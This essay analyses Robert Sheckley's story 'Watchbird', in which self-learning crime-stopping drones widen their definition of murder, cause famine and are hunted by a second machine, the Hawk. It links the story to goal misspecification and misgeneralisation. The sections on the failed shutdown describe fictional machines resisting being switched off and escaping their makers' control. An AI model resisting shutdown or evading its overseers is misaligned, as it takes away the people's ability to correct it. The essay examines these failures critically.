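# Robert Sheckley's "Watchbird" (1953): premise, plot and ending

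## The watchbird and Gelsen's objection to it

"Watchbird" is a science-fiction short story of about 7,200 words by the American writer Robert Sheckley. *Galaxy Science Fiction* published it in February 1953. The United States sends up thousands of small flying machines, called watchbirds, which sense when a murder is about to happen and stop it with an electric shock. As the machines learn, they extend their idea of murder from shootings to surgery, farming and switching off cars, until parts of the country face famine. The manufacturers then build a second learning machine, the Hawk, to destroy the watchbirds. In the last lines, a Hawk discovers that there are other living things to kill besides watchbirds.

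Sheckley was twenty-four when the story appeared and had been selling fiction for less than two years. He made his first sale in 1951, the year he graduated from New York University, according to Gerald Jonas's New York Times obituary, *Robert Sheckley, 77, Writer of Satirical Science Fiction, Is Dead* (2005). That story, "Final Examination", came out in *Imagination* in May 1952. By the end of that year *Galaxy* had printed at least three more. Two of them ran in the same issue, one under a pseudonym, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Sheckley, Robert*. The review site SFF Remembrance calls him the magazine's "comedian of choice" when H. L. Gold edited it. John Clute, in The Independent's *Robert Sheckley* (2005), ranks him with Philip K. Dick and Kurt Vonnegut among the satirists who set out to puncture the complacency of Eisenhower's America.

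Jonas thought Sheckley's real target was the self-delusion behind people's dreams of the future. "Watchbird" opens with seven manufacturers who have such a dream. They sit in a room full of cigar smoke, waiting for permission to carry out a plan they believe will save the human race.

### The machine and its deployment

Sheckley explains the science through a police captain who tries to remember what he read in the Sunday supplements. Officer Celtrics, who has just lost his job in Homicide after fifteen years, has asked him how the watchbirds work.

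He says scientists studying murderers found that people about to kill give off an unusual brain wave and that "their glands act funny, too." The scientists built a machine to flash a warning when it picked up these signals, but it was too big to move around, and few murderers came near it. They made a smaller unit and tried it in a few police stations, but the police could not get to the crime in time. So they made the detector fly and equipped it to deliver a shock when it arrived.

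Jesse Willis, in an essay for the site SFFaudio, calls the story "nothing like plausible", and Sheckley does not explain the biology in much detail. It matters to the story mainly for its one defect, which is that some murderers give off no signal. One of them, a hired gunman who appears later, feels nothing as he takes aim. To catch people like him, the makers have added learning circuits. The captain tells Celtrics that the watchbirds learn "just like people", and the circuits let each one form new definitions of murder from what it and the other watchbirds observe.

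The policemen also notice a legal gap before anyone in government does. One of them asks what crime has occurred if the machine stops a man before he commits a murder. Celtrics asks whether anybody arrests the man, and the captain has no idea how "they" will work that out. Sheckley plays this for comedy and moves on, but the gap is serious because the suspect gets no hearing beyond the watchbird's assessment of the situation.

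An unnamed government representative tells the manufacturers that the President, with the consent of Congress, has formed a watchbird division for every city and town. He divides the country into seven areas and gives each manufacturer a monopoly in one of them, reasoning that watchbird is a public service like the telephone and cannot have competition. The manufacturers get first call on strategic metals and manpower. One of them expects to distribute his first batch within the week, since the factories have been ready for months. Homicide shrinks to a skeleton crew, which the captain keeps because the birds still miss some murders, and Celtrics moves to Larceny.

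The companies have already agreed on the final standard equipment, so little is left to decide, and everyone at the meeting except the official has watchbirds to sell. At the very end, when the official asks for questions as a formality, a manufacturer named Gelsen asks whether the present model is the one they will build.

### The argument at the conference

Gelsen is the only one who objects. He says he is "one hundred per cent in favor of a machine to stop murder", but he opposes the learning circuits, which he thinks animate the machine and give it "a pseudo-consciousness". He sees a possible moral danger in letting a machine make decisions that rightfully belong to people.

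The representative reminds Gelsen of his own testimony that the watchbird would not be completely efficient without its learning circuits. A watchbird that could not learn would stop only an estimated 70 per cent of murders.

One of the company presidents then breaks in to say that the machine will merely back up what "honest men" have decided since time began. The representative thinks that is true, and adds two points of his own. Put together, the case against Gelsen runs like this:

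1. Murderers kill many innocent people every year.
2. There is no other way of stopping a murderer before he strikes.
3. The watchbird only enforces what honest people have always decided.
4. So it would be unfair to the victims to restrict the watchbird on philosophical grounds.

This argument is a decent defence of having watchbirds at all, but Gelsen had not proposed doing without them. He had raised a choice between a watchbird that learns and one that doesn't, and the argument looks much weaker as a reason to prefer the one that learns.

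Out of 100 attempted murders, the plain model stops about 70. The learning model stops those 70 and, if it does everything its makers hope, the other 30 too, so the dispute is only about those 30. The first premise is true, but most of the victims it refers to would be safe with either model. The second is false once the plain model is an option, because in about 70 of the 100 cases that model also reaches the murderer before he strikes.

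Sheckley gives no national figure, but if there were 10,000 attempts a year, and the 30 per cent that got past the plain model all succeeded, 3,000 people would die. The representative could have said that, and Gelsen would have struggled to reply, because he had nothing to weigh against those deaths. The 70 per cent estimate covers only the murderers a watchbird fails to stop, not how often it would strike somebody who was not a murderer. Nobody at the meeting has an estimate of that for either model, or asks for one.

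The third premise is the most interesting. A machine that reacts to a fixed set of signals, taken from people who were about to kill, more or less enforces an old human decision, but one that works out new definitions of murder goes beyond that decision. So the line about honest men fits the watchbird Gelsen would have accepted, but it is doubtful that it fits the one he objected to.

In the 1954 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, drew the distinction that Gelsen was missing. A builder can give a learning machine a preference, which is only a tendency towards some behaviour, or a constraint, which fixes the behaviour unalterably. In Wiener's example, a chess machine that learns without the rules of chess as constraints "may change without notice" into a machine doing a totally different task. If the rules are fixed, the machine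 can still learn tactics.

That suggests a third kind of watchbird, which nobody at the conference mentions. Its makers would define murder themselves and let the machine learn only how to detect one in advance. It might have caught some of the silent 30 without being free to redefine the crime. But someone would first have had to write down what murder is, which turns out to be harder than anyone at the conference supposes.

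Wiener would also have been uneasy with Gelsen's preferred model. He thought a decision-making machine that could not learn would be "completely literal-minded", and he warned against letting one govern our conduct unless we had first examined the laws of its action. A watchbird that could not learn would have made mistakes of its own, but they would have stayed the same over time, so an engineer could have found and corrected them.

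Gelsen says none of this. Asked whether he agrees, he unhappily answers "Yes, I suppose I do", and the conference breaks up. SFF Remembrance finds it tragic that he has a bad feeling about the watchbirds but cannot say how they would go wrong. The trouble is partly his wording. Because he talks about what is rightfully Man's, the representative can treat the objection as philosophy and weigh it against people being killed. A question about error rates would have been harder to dismiss, but Gelsen handles cost and production, and by his own account he has left the workings of the machine to his engineers.

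### Macintyre's thermometer

Gelsen asks Macintyre, his chief engineer and friend, whether there might be some danger in machine thinking. Macintyre was a consultant on the original watchbird six years earlier and has been "eating, drinking and sleeping" the project ever since, but he has never needed to have an opinion of it.

Macintyre believes he knows this worry. People are afraid, he says, that their machines will wake up and decide to go out and rule the world. Gelsen half admits to it, which is a mistake, because it is the version of his fear that Macintyre can answer. A calculator at M.I.T. is far more complex than a watchbird and has no consciousness. Gelsen points out that the watchbirds can learn. So can all the new calculators, says Macintyre. (This was generous to the calculators of 1953. Wiener, a year later, still described the technique of building learning machines as very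 imperfect.)

Gelsen then raises his most relevant objection in the early part of the story, that the watchbirds can act on what they learn and "No one is monitoring them." Macintyre never answers this. Instead he gives an engineer's assurance that a watchbird is no more dangerous than a car, an IBM calculator or a thermometer, because it has no more consciousness or will than they have. Watchbirds, he says, respond to certain stimuli by carrying out certain operations.

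Macintyre's argument assumes, without his saying so, that a machine without consciousness or will cannot be especially dangerous. But two machines on his own list, a car and a thermometer, are equally unconscious, and the car is far more dangerous, so awareness can't explain the difference. The more obvious explanations are what a machine can do and what sets it off. A thermometer only shows a temperature, and always the same one for the same heat. A watchbird dives on people and electrocutes them, and what sets it off changes from week to week.

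Sheckley upholds Macintyre's premise that the watchbirds are not conscious throughout the story. Even when the disaster is at its worst and they are killing farmers, the narrator describes them as "Without consciousness", with no sense of accomplishment and no fear of failure, "obeying each stimulus as it came". These are nearly Macintyre's own words. When the watchbirds begin to attack the engineers who try to switch them off, they do so because their definition of a living organism has been stretched, not because they wish to survive. David Horwich, writing in Strange Horizons, counts "Watchbird" among the stories dominated by Sheckley's Frankenstein theme, by which he means the hidden dangers and drawbacks of science and technology. That is fair, although the watchbirds, unlike Frankenstein's monster, never become conscious.

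Macintyre's second argument is that the watchbirds are unemotional. He says nobody should fear them, because nobody can bribe or drug them. Incorruptibility is a real advantage in a policeman, but the same trait makes it impossible to reason with a watchbird. Later in the story, a motorist tries and fails to explain to one that his car is not alive.

People still have this argument about real machines. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) takes roughly Macintyre's side, holding that chatbots built on large language models lack any sentience or motivation to mislead, enslave or exterminate humans. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) takes the other side, arguing that even a completely unconscious system could pose risks if it can tell when people are overseeing it and adapt its behaviour accordingly. Watchbirds lack that ability, but they are widely deployed and have a critical job. *How Could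 AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that either condition may make a system of fairly limited intelligence highly consequential, and it treats neither capability nor agency as requiring consciousness.

*Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) offers a subtler defence of unconscious machines. It argues that an AI with good grounds for believing that it was not conscious would have less reason to put its own interests above ours, though people could still use it in dangerous ways. This defence depends on what the machine believes about itself, which Macintyre does not address. He knows that the watchbirds are mere machines, but nobody has given them that information, so nothing in their circuits contradicts them when they later count themselves among the living organisms they must protect.

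### The maker's share

Gelsen is not reassured, but he has few arguments left. He tells Macintyre that he sometimes feels like the man who invented dynamite and thought people would use it only to blow up tree stumps. Macintyre points out that Gelsen did not invent the watchbird. Gelsen answers, "I still feel morally responsible because I manufacture them."

Gelsen's position is unusual among the manufacturers, who at this stage are happy to take credit for saving the world and will later insist that the government was responsible. His actions also conflict with it. In the same conversation he says he has been thinking of getting out of the business, and realizes only as he says it that this is true, but he stays. Macintyre recites the five conditions, which are the purpose and rules built into every watchbird, and asks whether Gelsen sees how foolproof it is. Gelsen supposes so. Left alone,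 he decides that nothing can be wrong and sends for the first week's reports, which his secretary has already described as wonderful.

For a while the watchbirds reduce violent crime, first by half and then by half again, and people walk in the parks after dusk. Thieves and embezzlers carry on as before, but Gelsen reflects that lost money, unlike a lost life, can be recovered. He is ready to admit that he was wrong about the watchbirds.

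The figures do not quite show that. Two successive halvings of violent crime make a fall of 75 per cent, and Gelsen had estimated that watchbirds without learning circuits would stop 70 per cent of murders. The comparison is rough, because violent crime and murder are different quantities. Still, he might have expected most of this fall from the plain model he had wanted, so it is very little evidence about the learning circuits that had worried him. He is still relieved when Macintyre comes into the office, looking annoyed and a little embarrassed, to report that a watchbird has knocked out a man in a slaughterhouse.

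## How the meaning of murder widens

The watchbird in the slaughterhouse was following its instructions. These are the five conditions, which Macintyre had recited to Gelsen to show how foolproof the machine was. In plain words, except for the definition of murder, which is exact, they are:

1. The watchbird's purpose is to stop living organisms from committing murder.
2. Murder is "an act of violence, consisting of breaking, mangling, maltreating or otherwise stopping the functions", as Macintyre puts it, "of a living organism by a living organism."
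3. Most murderers give themselves away by certain chemical and electrical changes.
4. Some living organisms commit murder without showing those changes.
5. The watchbird can find them by looking for anything that fits condition two.

The word "human" does not appear in the list. This would have mattered much less in the simpler machine Gelsen wanted, which would have had only the first three conditions, since the last two are there only for the learning circuits. That machine would have dived only when it picked up the chemical and electrical signs. Scientists had found those signs by studying human murderers, so the signs would probably have limited the machine to human murderers, however broad its definition of murder. Conditions four and five remove that limit. They let a watchbird act against an organism that shows no signs, as long as what the organism is doing fits condition two.

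When Macintyre reassures Gelsen, he also leaves two things off his list that Sheckley mentions later in the story: a built-in order to return to the factory after a set time, and a provision for killing a murderer if all other means fail.

When a watchbird senses something, it checks the sensation against the data in its memory and dives if the two match. Afterwards it works out what was new about the incident and sends this to all the other watchbirds, which send back what they have learned. Thousands of machines exchange facts, methods and whole definitions this way, and nobody monitors them. SFF Remembrance points out that, as a result, when one watchbird expands the definition of murder, they all do.

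Nothing in the story suggests that the network can detect its mistakes. If a watchbird shocks a man who was not a murderer, it receives no correction, and the incident becomes another example of murder for the other watchbirds to look for.

### The first interventions

Dinelli, the first person a watchbird stops, is the sort of murderer its makers had in mind. He is a frightened thief pointing a gun at a big grocer, who keeps walking towards him. The watchbird detects his intent from his glands and brain waves, and its shock knocks him down as his gun fires into a display of breakfast food. The watchbird learns several new facts about murder from the encounter.

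Roger Greco, the hired killer, shows none of the usual signs. Two watchbirds pick him out at night by extrapolating from information on the network, and one dives while the other goes back to its patrol. Greco gets up after the first shock and tries to aim again after the second. The third shock kills him, because a watchbird must protect the victim whatever happens to the murderer. The man he was waiting for walks to his car without noticing anything. This is the last time Sheckley shows the learning circuits working exactly as their makers hoped.

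The next case is the slaughterhouse worker. Gelsen guesses at once that the watchbirds now count killing animals as murder, and he tells Macintyre to have the packers mechanize their slaughtering. The idea is cleverer than he seems to realize, because under condition two only a living organism can commit murder, so a machine that kills cattle is exempt. The exemption would last only until the watchbirds decided that machines were alive.

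A watchbird then breaks up an execution. It knocks down the warden and a guard as each reaches for the switch of the electric chair. It then knocks down a second guard, who has drawn his gun and is shouting, "This isn't murder, you idiot!" The guard is legally right, but condition two makes no exception for lawful killing.

Farmer Ollister is whipping a horse that won't pull, but he isn't trying to kill anything, so the watchbirds have now moved from preventing killing to preventing violence in general. The word "maltreating" in their definition of murder just about covers what he does. On a strict reading it might not, since "otherwise stopping the functions" implies that maltreatment counts only when it stops the animal's functions, and the horse would have survived.

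After that a watchbird stops a deer hunter before he can fire, and hundreds of complaints reach Gelsen's office. One is from a fisherman who can't fish although his family is starving. Washington orders a temporary shutdown.

### The failed shutdown

The watchbirds have no central control, so nobody can switch them all off at once. Each bird returns to its factory once a week for a repair check, and the engineers have to turn it off then. Monroe, a manufacturer on the Coast, has already shut down about a quarter of its birds when Gelsen's plant gets the order.

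Meanwhile, an old man chases a fly around a room with a rolled newspaper. The watchbirds give him only a mild shock, but his heart is weak and the shock kills him. He is the first person in the story killed by the watchbirds who had not tried to kill another human being.

In Gelsen's repair room, meanwhile, the senior control engineer has tried to turn a watchbird off and is lying in a corner, just coming round from the shock. His assistant doesn't think any more birds will come. Gelsen works out what must have happened:

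- Engineers at the Monroe plant stopped the functions of some watchbirds, and the rest of the network received the data.
- Stopping the functions of a living organism is murder.
- The watchbirds had not settled what a living organism was. They carried on most of the functions of one, and nobody had told them that they weren't one.
- So they concluded that they were alive and that switching them off was murder.

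Gelsen thinks the watchbirds were "forced to assume" this, but the five conditions left the question open, and the birds made a bad inference. Murder stops an organism's functions, but it does not follow that anything whose functions stop must have been an organism. The birds had a chance to make this inference because the shutdown was slow. Three quarters of Monroe's birds and most of everyone else's were still running, and could learn from what happened to the others.

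From then on, the watchbirds' built-in command to return to the factory conflicts with their stronger command to preserve life, which now includes their own. They stop returning, and the engineers lose their only way to shut them down.

A watchbird next stops a surgeon who has just begun an incision. It drives him away from the table and stands guard while his patient dies. Jackson, who has been driving for seven hours, then pulls over for a nap. He reaches twice for the ignition key to turn off the engine, and a watchbird knocks him back each time. It reasons that watchbirds are alive, and that a car must be alive too because it is also made of metal and runs. Watchbirds protect radios by the same reasoning. When somebody turns a radio off, its voice stops, its tubes lose their glow and it grows cold.

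The watchbirds also decide, for reasons Sheckley doesn't give, that the Earth is a living organism, and they stop farmers from ploughing it. They protect trees, grain, potatoes and even bacteria, and they police animals and plants as well as people. They kill wolves for attacking rabbits, rabbits for eating vegetables, creepers for strangling trees, and a butterfly for "outraging a rose."

### Whether better wording would have helped

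Before the shutdown fails, Macintyre thinks he has found the problem. He says everybody had assumed that the watchbirds would think as people do, and adds, "We ought to have qualified the conditions." Gelsen replies that to do this properly "we'd have to know just why and what murder is", and that "if we knew that, we wouldn't need the watchbirds." Macintyre doubts this and says the watchbirds just have to be told that some things that look like murder are not.

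Since 1948, *Title 18* of the U.S. Code has defined murder more narrowly, as "the unlawful killing of a human being with malice aforethought." The table compares the two definitions on the story's main cases.

| What a watchbird stops | Is it murder under condition two, as written? | Why it is not murder under the federal definition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slaughter, hunting, fishing, swatting a fly | Yes | The victim is not human |
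| An execution | Yes | It is lawful |
| Whipping a horse | Only if maltreatment is enough by itself | The victim is not human, and survives |
| Surgery | Doubtful, since the surgeon cuts the patient to keep the patient's functions going | There is no malice |
| Harvesting grain, or a rabbit eating vegetables | Yes | The victim is not human |
| Turning off a car, a radio or a watchbird | Only if machines are living organisms | The victim is not human |
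| Ploughing | Only if the Earth is a living organism | The victim is not human |

Much of the disaster was therefore in the definition from the start. Pullman (2020), in *The Three Lessons of the Watchbirds and the Hawks*, rightly calls it too broad because it covers living organisms, while the traditional definition covers only human beings. But Pullman also says that the watchbirds' actions follow from their revisions of the definition, and most of these cases required no revision, since cows and potatoes are living organisms by any account. Theory and Practice's *Watchbird (1953) by Robert Sheckley*, a short blog note, attributes the catastrophe to learning combined with absolute literal-mindedness, which seems closer. Once the watchbirds no longer needed the chemical and electrical signs, a literal reading of condition two was enough to stop the fishing and the harvest. Stopping Jackson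 from turning off his car did require a new idea of what is alive.

Macintyre has a point, because if the makers had used a one-sentence legal definition of murder, they would have spared the fishermen, the farmers and the prison warden.

Gelsen is still right that nobody could qualify the conditions properly without knowing what murder is. The federal definition works because people apply it. "Unlawful" brings in the rest of the law, including self-defence, and "malice aforethought" is a judgement about somebody's state of mind. Courts decide these questions after a death, with witnesses and plenty of time, but a watchbird has to decide them a moment before, and in a case like Greco's the killer's mind shows very little to detect. The makers would also have had to stop the learning circuits from changing the new wording, since a machine that can extend "living organism" to the Earth might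 in time extend "human being" too.

The other half of Gelsen's answer, that people who knew what murder was wouldn't need the watchbirds, is wrong. Greco knew what murder was, and he did it for a living. The police knew too, but they couldn't get to the crime in time. Perhaps Gelsen means that if we understood *why* people kill, we could remove the causes and do without the machines. That is more plausible, but why people kill is a different question from what murder is, and we could tell a watchbird to leave fishermen alone without answering it.

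AI researchers now have names for two failures like these. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "goal misspecification" for cases where the goal a system receives is an imperfect stand-in for the one its developers intended, as with a definition of murder that includes fishing. It uses "goal misgeneralisation" for cases where a system draws the wrong general lesson from its training data. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The watchbirds' conclusion that cars are alive is closer to misgeneralisation, though the match is loose because they start from a written definition. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both failures can occur in one system, as they do in the watchbirds.

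### Why the watchbirds begin to shock to kill

Until this point the watchbirds have killed on purpose only as a last resort, as they did with Greco. They now begin to kill routinely because of a statistical mistake.

The watchbirds find that murder and violent crime have increased geometrically since they began work. Their count has risen because each new definition of murder covers more acts. They conclude that their first methods have failed, and turn to the provision that allows them to kill a murderer when all else fails.

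Suppose that each month the people of a fishing town attempt 10 murders and catch 5,000 fish. In the first month the watchbirds count 10 murders. Once they decide that killing a fish is murder, they count 5,010, and murder seems to have risen about five hundredfold, although the townspeople are behaving as they did before. If the watchbirds had recounted the first month under the new definition, they would have found 5,010 murders then too. They might even have found that murder was falling, because people soon learn what the watchbirds treat as murder and stop doing it.

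The mistake also reinforces itself. As the watchbirds learn, they count more acts as murder, and the higher count strengthens their case for killing. A new definition can raise the count faster than anything people do can lower it.

The police have a different figure. The captain tells Officer Celtrics that homicide has gone up by fifty per cent. He means people killing people, so this rise is real and doesn't depend on the watchbirds' definitions. Celtrics says the watchbirds are too busy "guarding cars and slugging spiders." That would explain a return to the old murder rate, but not a rise above it. The captain had cut Homicide to a skeleton crew, which can't have helped, and parts of the country are going hungry, but the story doesn't confirm what caused the rise.

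### Starvation

The watchbirds stop the slaughterhouses in Chicago, but the cattle they save starve to death in their pens because farmers in the Midwest can't cut hay. Fishing boats stay at their moorings, and farmers die trying to bring in the crops. The watchbirds don't respond to starvation because, the narrator explains, it is "an act of omission", and they respond only to acts of commission. This also follows from condition two, which requires an act of violence, since a starving cow has no attacker for them to shock.

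People also draw this distinction, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* sets out the dispute over how much it matters. In a well-known pair of cases by the philosopher James Rachels, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and lets him die. Rachels thinks Jones behaves no better than Smith, and concludes that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. The philosopher Quinn replies that doing harm requires much stronger justification than allowing it, but accepts that letting someone die without justification may be just as bad as killing without justification. The watchbirds' position is more extreme than Quinn's, because they give no weight to the deaths they allow.

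It is doubtful that the watchbirds merely allow the famine. One test in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is whether the harm would have happened if the agent had been absent. Philosophers have found counterexamples to the test, but it gives a sensible answer here. Without the watchbirds, the farmers would have harvested the grain. The farmers are the ones who fail to feed anybody, but they fail because a watchbird will kill them if they try.

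SFF Remembrance applies the idea of omission more broadly than the story does, suggesting that the watchbirds kill by omission when they stun somebody with a weak heart. But a watchbird killed the old man with the newspaper by shocking him, just as a driver who runs somebody over without realizing it has still killed that person.

The watchbirds also overlook that their definition of murder, applied consistently, would require them to turn on each other, a point the story never raises. Condition two counts a killing as murder only if a living organism does it, so nothing the watchbirds did could be murder while they were just machines. They lost that exemption when they decided that they were alive. A watchbird that electrocutes a farmer is now a living organism violently stopping the functions of another, so by their own definition the other watchbirds ought to stop it. Their permission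 to kill murderers would not exempt them, since the prison warden also had permission to kill and they knocked him down.

The watchbirds stay away from the factories to avoid being murdered, so they miss their repairs. Only wear and tear is reducing their numbers, and Macintyre thinks they will run down in six months to a year. Gelsen asks him what people are going to eat in six months.

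## The Hawk and the ending

Macintyre answers only that they must do something "quick and fast." Besides the famine, Gelsen mentions floods and a rising death rate. The makers can either wait for the watchbirds to wear out or find a way to bring them down sooner.

### The rabbits of Australia

Macintyre gets the idea for the counter-machine while half listening to Gelsen. He says the situation reminds him of the rabbit plague in Australia, where hardly any rabbits are left because somebody found a germ that attacked only them. He thinks mosquitoes spread it. Gelsen tells him to work on that and to call the other companies' engineers. This order leads to the counter-machine, which Gelsen will soon be the only person to oppose.

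The germ is real and was recent news in February 1953. A landowner in Victoria had introduced 13 wild European rabbits in 1859, and by 1949 Australia had an estimated 600 million, according to the NSW Government. In 1950 scientists released the myxoma virus, which causes myxomatosis, at five places along the Murray River. Heavy rain that summer bred many mosquitoes, which carried the virus from rabbit to rabbit, and from December it spread across the south-east of the country.

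The virus killed as many as 99.8 per cent of the rabbits it infected and nearly wiped out some local populations, according to *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses*, a scientific review. Nobody could count the dead across the country, but observers at the time guessed that the first outbreak killed tens of millions. If there really were 600 million rabbits to begin with, most survived that outbreak, so Macintyre's "hardly any left" was true only of some districts.

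The rabbits later made a partial recovery. Milder strains of the virus displaced the original, because a rabbit that took longer to die gave mosquitoes more time to pick up the infection. Surviving rabbits also passed on their resistance. At Lake Urana in New South Wales, researchers gave the same strain to rabbits from successive generations and found that the death rate fell from 90 per cent to 26 per cent over seven annual outbreaks. Even so, in the early 1990s the rabbit population was perhaps 5 per cent of its old level in farming country and 25 per cent in the rangelands. Australia now has about 200 million rabbits, and the number is rising, according to the AAP news report *Rabbit plague looms amid calls for new biocontrols*.

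This is a fairly encouraging precedent for setting a natural enemy on a pest. But the release was safe because the myxoma virus infects only rabbits and their close relatives. Nobody had to design that limit, and scientists had tested for it in the 1930s, long before the release. When people still worried that the virus might make them ill, three prominent scientists injected themselves with it to show that it wouldn't. Macintyre says that the germ attacked only rabbits, but he and the other engineers build their machine without such a limit.

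### The second conference

The seven manufacturers meet the government representative again, a few weeks after they had expected to save the world. The president of Monroe says that they do not feel responsible. He argues that Watchbird was a government project, so the government must accept responsibility, "both moral and financial." The representative says that this need not concern them now. He praises the engineers and authorizes them to carry out their plan.

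Gelsen objects again, agreeing that the plan will work against the watchbirds but fearing that "the cure will be worse than the disease." The president of Monroe answers that people are dying, crops are going to ruin, and they must stop the watchbirds at once. The representative asks Gelsen what he would do instead. Gelsen needs all his courage to suggest letting the watchbirds run down by themselves, and the suggestion nearly causes a riot.

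He never gets to make the case for waiting, which is stronger than the others admit. The wait should last a year at most, and the harm should lessen as the watchbirds wear out. There are too few of them to enforce all their rules, and Sheckley calls their control "spasmodic", so some farmers could presumably bring in a crop unnoticed. The government could ration whatever food is in store. Nobody can limit the harm from a new learning machine in the same way, and the last one had looked perfect for its first few weeks.

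However, a year is long enough to miss both a planting and a harvest. The harm from waiting is also uncertain, because Macintyre's figure is an estimate for machines that nobody has run without repairs, and the watchbirds are still finding new things to forbid. Gelsen has no plan for feeding anyone in the meantime, although he raised the question with Macintyre himself.

The president of Monroe is probably right, then, that they can't just wait. But Gelsen makes it easy for him to win the argument. At the first conference Gelsen accepted the machine and objected to one part of it, but now he rejects it entirely, telling the others that they can't cure human problems by mechanization. As a result, nobody discusses how to make it safer.

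The representative calls Gelsen overwrought. He says the President orders all of them to carry out the plan, and that refusing will be treason. The U.S. Constitution limits treason to making war on the United States or helping its enemies, so the representative stretches the word about as far as the watchbirds stretched "murder". Gelsen promises to cooperate to the best of his ability. The assembly lines must be running within the week.

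### The Hawk

The Hawk first appears in a fight with a watchbird whose parts have slipped out of line after weeks of continuous work. The watchbird swoops to save a fly from a spider and detects something above it. A bolt of power just misses its wing. It fires back, but the Hawk is too heavily insulated for the shock to affect it, and another bolt goes through the wing. As the watchbird falls, it correctly warns the others of a new menace to living organisms, "the deadliest yet."

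Macintyre tells Gelsen that the Hawks are stronger, faster and better armoured than the watchbirds. They also learn faster and have special learning circuits for hunting. They control themselves because their makers thought remote control would be too slow. They have no restricting circuits to limit what they can treat as prey, again for the sake of speed. Macintyre had offered to design a restricting circuit for the watchbirds on the day Washington ordered the shutdown, so when he helped build the Hawks without one, he knew the watchbirds had lacked it too.

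This was a worse mistake than the makers' original one. Murder is hard to define, and Gelsen had said that nobody could qualify the watchbirds' conditions properly without knowing what it is. The Hawks' makers only had to define a watchbird, and they had built every watchbird to the same agreed design. They could have fixed that definition and still let the Hawks learn anything about how to hunt watchbirds. This might have taken extra days or weeks, while people went hungry, but nobody at the conference asks how long it would take.

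The Hawks bring down 72 watchbirds one day and 50 the next. Sheckley says only that there are thousands of watchbirds. If there are 5,000 and the daily figures cover the whole country, the Hawks would destroy them all in about 69 days at 72 a day, or 100 days at 50 a day. Either is much better than waiting six months to a year for them to wear out. If there are 10,000, destroying them at 50 a day would take 200 days, by which time many might have worn out anyway.

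The drop from 72 to 50 is also a bad sign. The watchbirds are learning to take cover and are trying what Macintyre calls "a lot of stunts", and each one that goes down sends the others more information. If the daily catch kept falling by the same proportion, the Hawks would get only about 236 watchbirds in total, including the first 72. Two days are too few to establish a trend, and Macintyre is confident that the numbers will pick up because the Hawks learn faster than the watchbirds. The plan therefore depends on the Hawks' ability to learn, which also makes them dangerous.

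Gelsen barely responds to the figures. He has several dozen lawsuits on his desk, which he is sending on to the government. He goes to the window to look at the sky and asks what the Hawks will hunt after they get all the watchbirds. Macintyre hasn't thought about it. Gelsen suggests that he had better design something to hunt down the Hawks, "just to be on the safe side". Macintyre doesn't answer when Gelsen points out that this new machine would have to be even more self-sufficient.

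Australia did need a successor to its first virus, myxoma. *Rabbit Biocontrol*, by CSIRO, the national science agency that had released myxoma, describes how the agency began releasing a second virus in 1996, after resistance and milder strains had let rabbit numbers climb again. Gelsen worries instead about a killer that stays effective and runs out of things to kill.

### The last lines

In the final scene, a Hawk is closing in on a watchbird. Sheckley describes the Hawk's state in a few short steps:

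1. Its sole function is to kill.
2. "At present" it is driven towards a certain type of living organism, "metallic like itself."
3. It has just discovered that there are other types of living organisms.
4. They have to be "murdered" too.

The words "at present" matter most because the Hawk is hunting the only kind of living organism it knows about, and nothing in its circuits limits it to that kind. When it learns that there are others, its existing drive to kill applies to them too.

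The watchbirds went wrong because "living organism" was left undefined, and they found more to protect each time they broadened its meaning. The Hawk has the same undefined phrase but is built to kill, so it will find more and more to kill. It also learns in the opposite direction, starting with machines and moving on to everything else.

The Hawk correctly discovers that there are other types of living organisms, but it already believed, wrongly, that watchbirds are alive. Sheckley doesn't explain whether the Hawk got that belief from the engineers or acquired it in flight.

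Even Gelsen was too optimistic in assuming that the Hawks would destroy the watchbirds first. The Hawks have been flying for only a few days, and at 50 to 72 kills a day they have probably destroyed a few hundred. In the story, a single Hawk makes the discovery while most of the watchbirds are probably still flying, whereas Pullman has the Hawks turning on humans after killing most of the watchbirds. Humans are an obvious target, but the last lines don't mention them.

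Pullman also guesses that people will build more and more capable machines until the machines exterminate them, and that the machines will then break down one by one with nobody to repair them. Gelsen's remark about an even more self-sufficient machine supports this guess, but other outcomes are possible. The Hawks may need repairs as much as the watchbirds did, in which case they might wear out before they had killed everybody. If the Hawk counts itself as a living organism, Hawks may start hunting each other. The remaining watchbirds already treat the Hawks as a menace to living things, so they might defend people against the Hawks.

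### Critics on the ending

Several readers saw the ending coming. SFF Remembrance more or less anticipated it and suspects that a writer as prolific as Sheckley was bound to rely on a formula. Matthew Wuertz, in Black Gate's *Galaxy Science Fiction, February 1953*, found the theme too familiar, though he wondered whether that was just a drawback of reading old stories whose ideas are no longer new. Theory and Practice, by contrast, called the story "timely" in April 2026.

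The ending is predictable, but Sheckley can hardly have meant it as a surprise. Gelsen warns the conference that the cure will be worse than the disease, and shortly before the end he asks the question that the last lines answer. The reader has only to learn how soon a Hawk will turn and why, and most of the irony is in its reasoning.

The ending also reminded SFF Remembrance of "The Leech", which Sheckley had published in *Galaxy* two months earlier under the name Phillips Barbee. In that story, a spore from space lands on a farm in New York State and grows by absorbing matter and energy, including the energy of atomic bombs. An anthropologist remembers Antaeus, the wrestler in Greek myth who was invincible as long as he touched the earth, so the scientists lure the leech into space with a ship full of radioactive material. They nearly feed it the Sun by mistake but turn it away in time.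 Then the general in charge sets off a hydrogen bomb he has hidden in the ship, and the leech bursts into billions of spores.

In both "The Leech" and "Watchbird," somebody finds a remedy by analogy, people apply it in a hurry, and the last lines reveal a bigger problem. But Sheckley places the blame differently. The general in "The Leech" wrecks a working plan out of personal pride, without telling the scientists. In "Watchbird," the engineers submit the plan themselves, everyone at the conference except Gelsen supports it, and the Hawk does what they built it to do.

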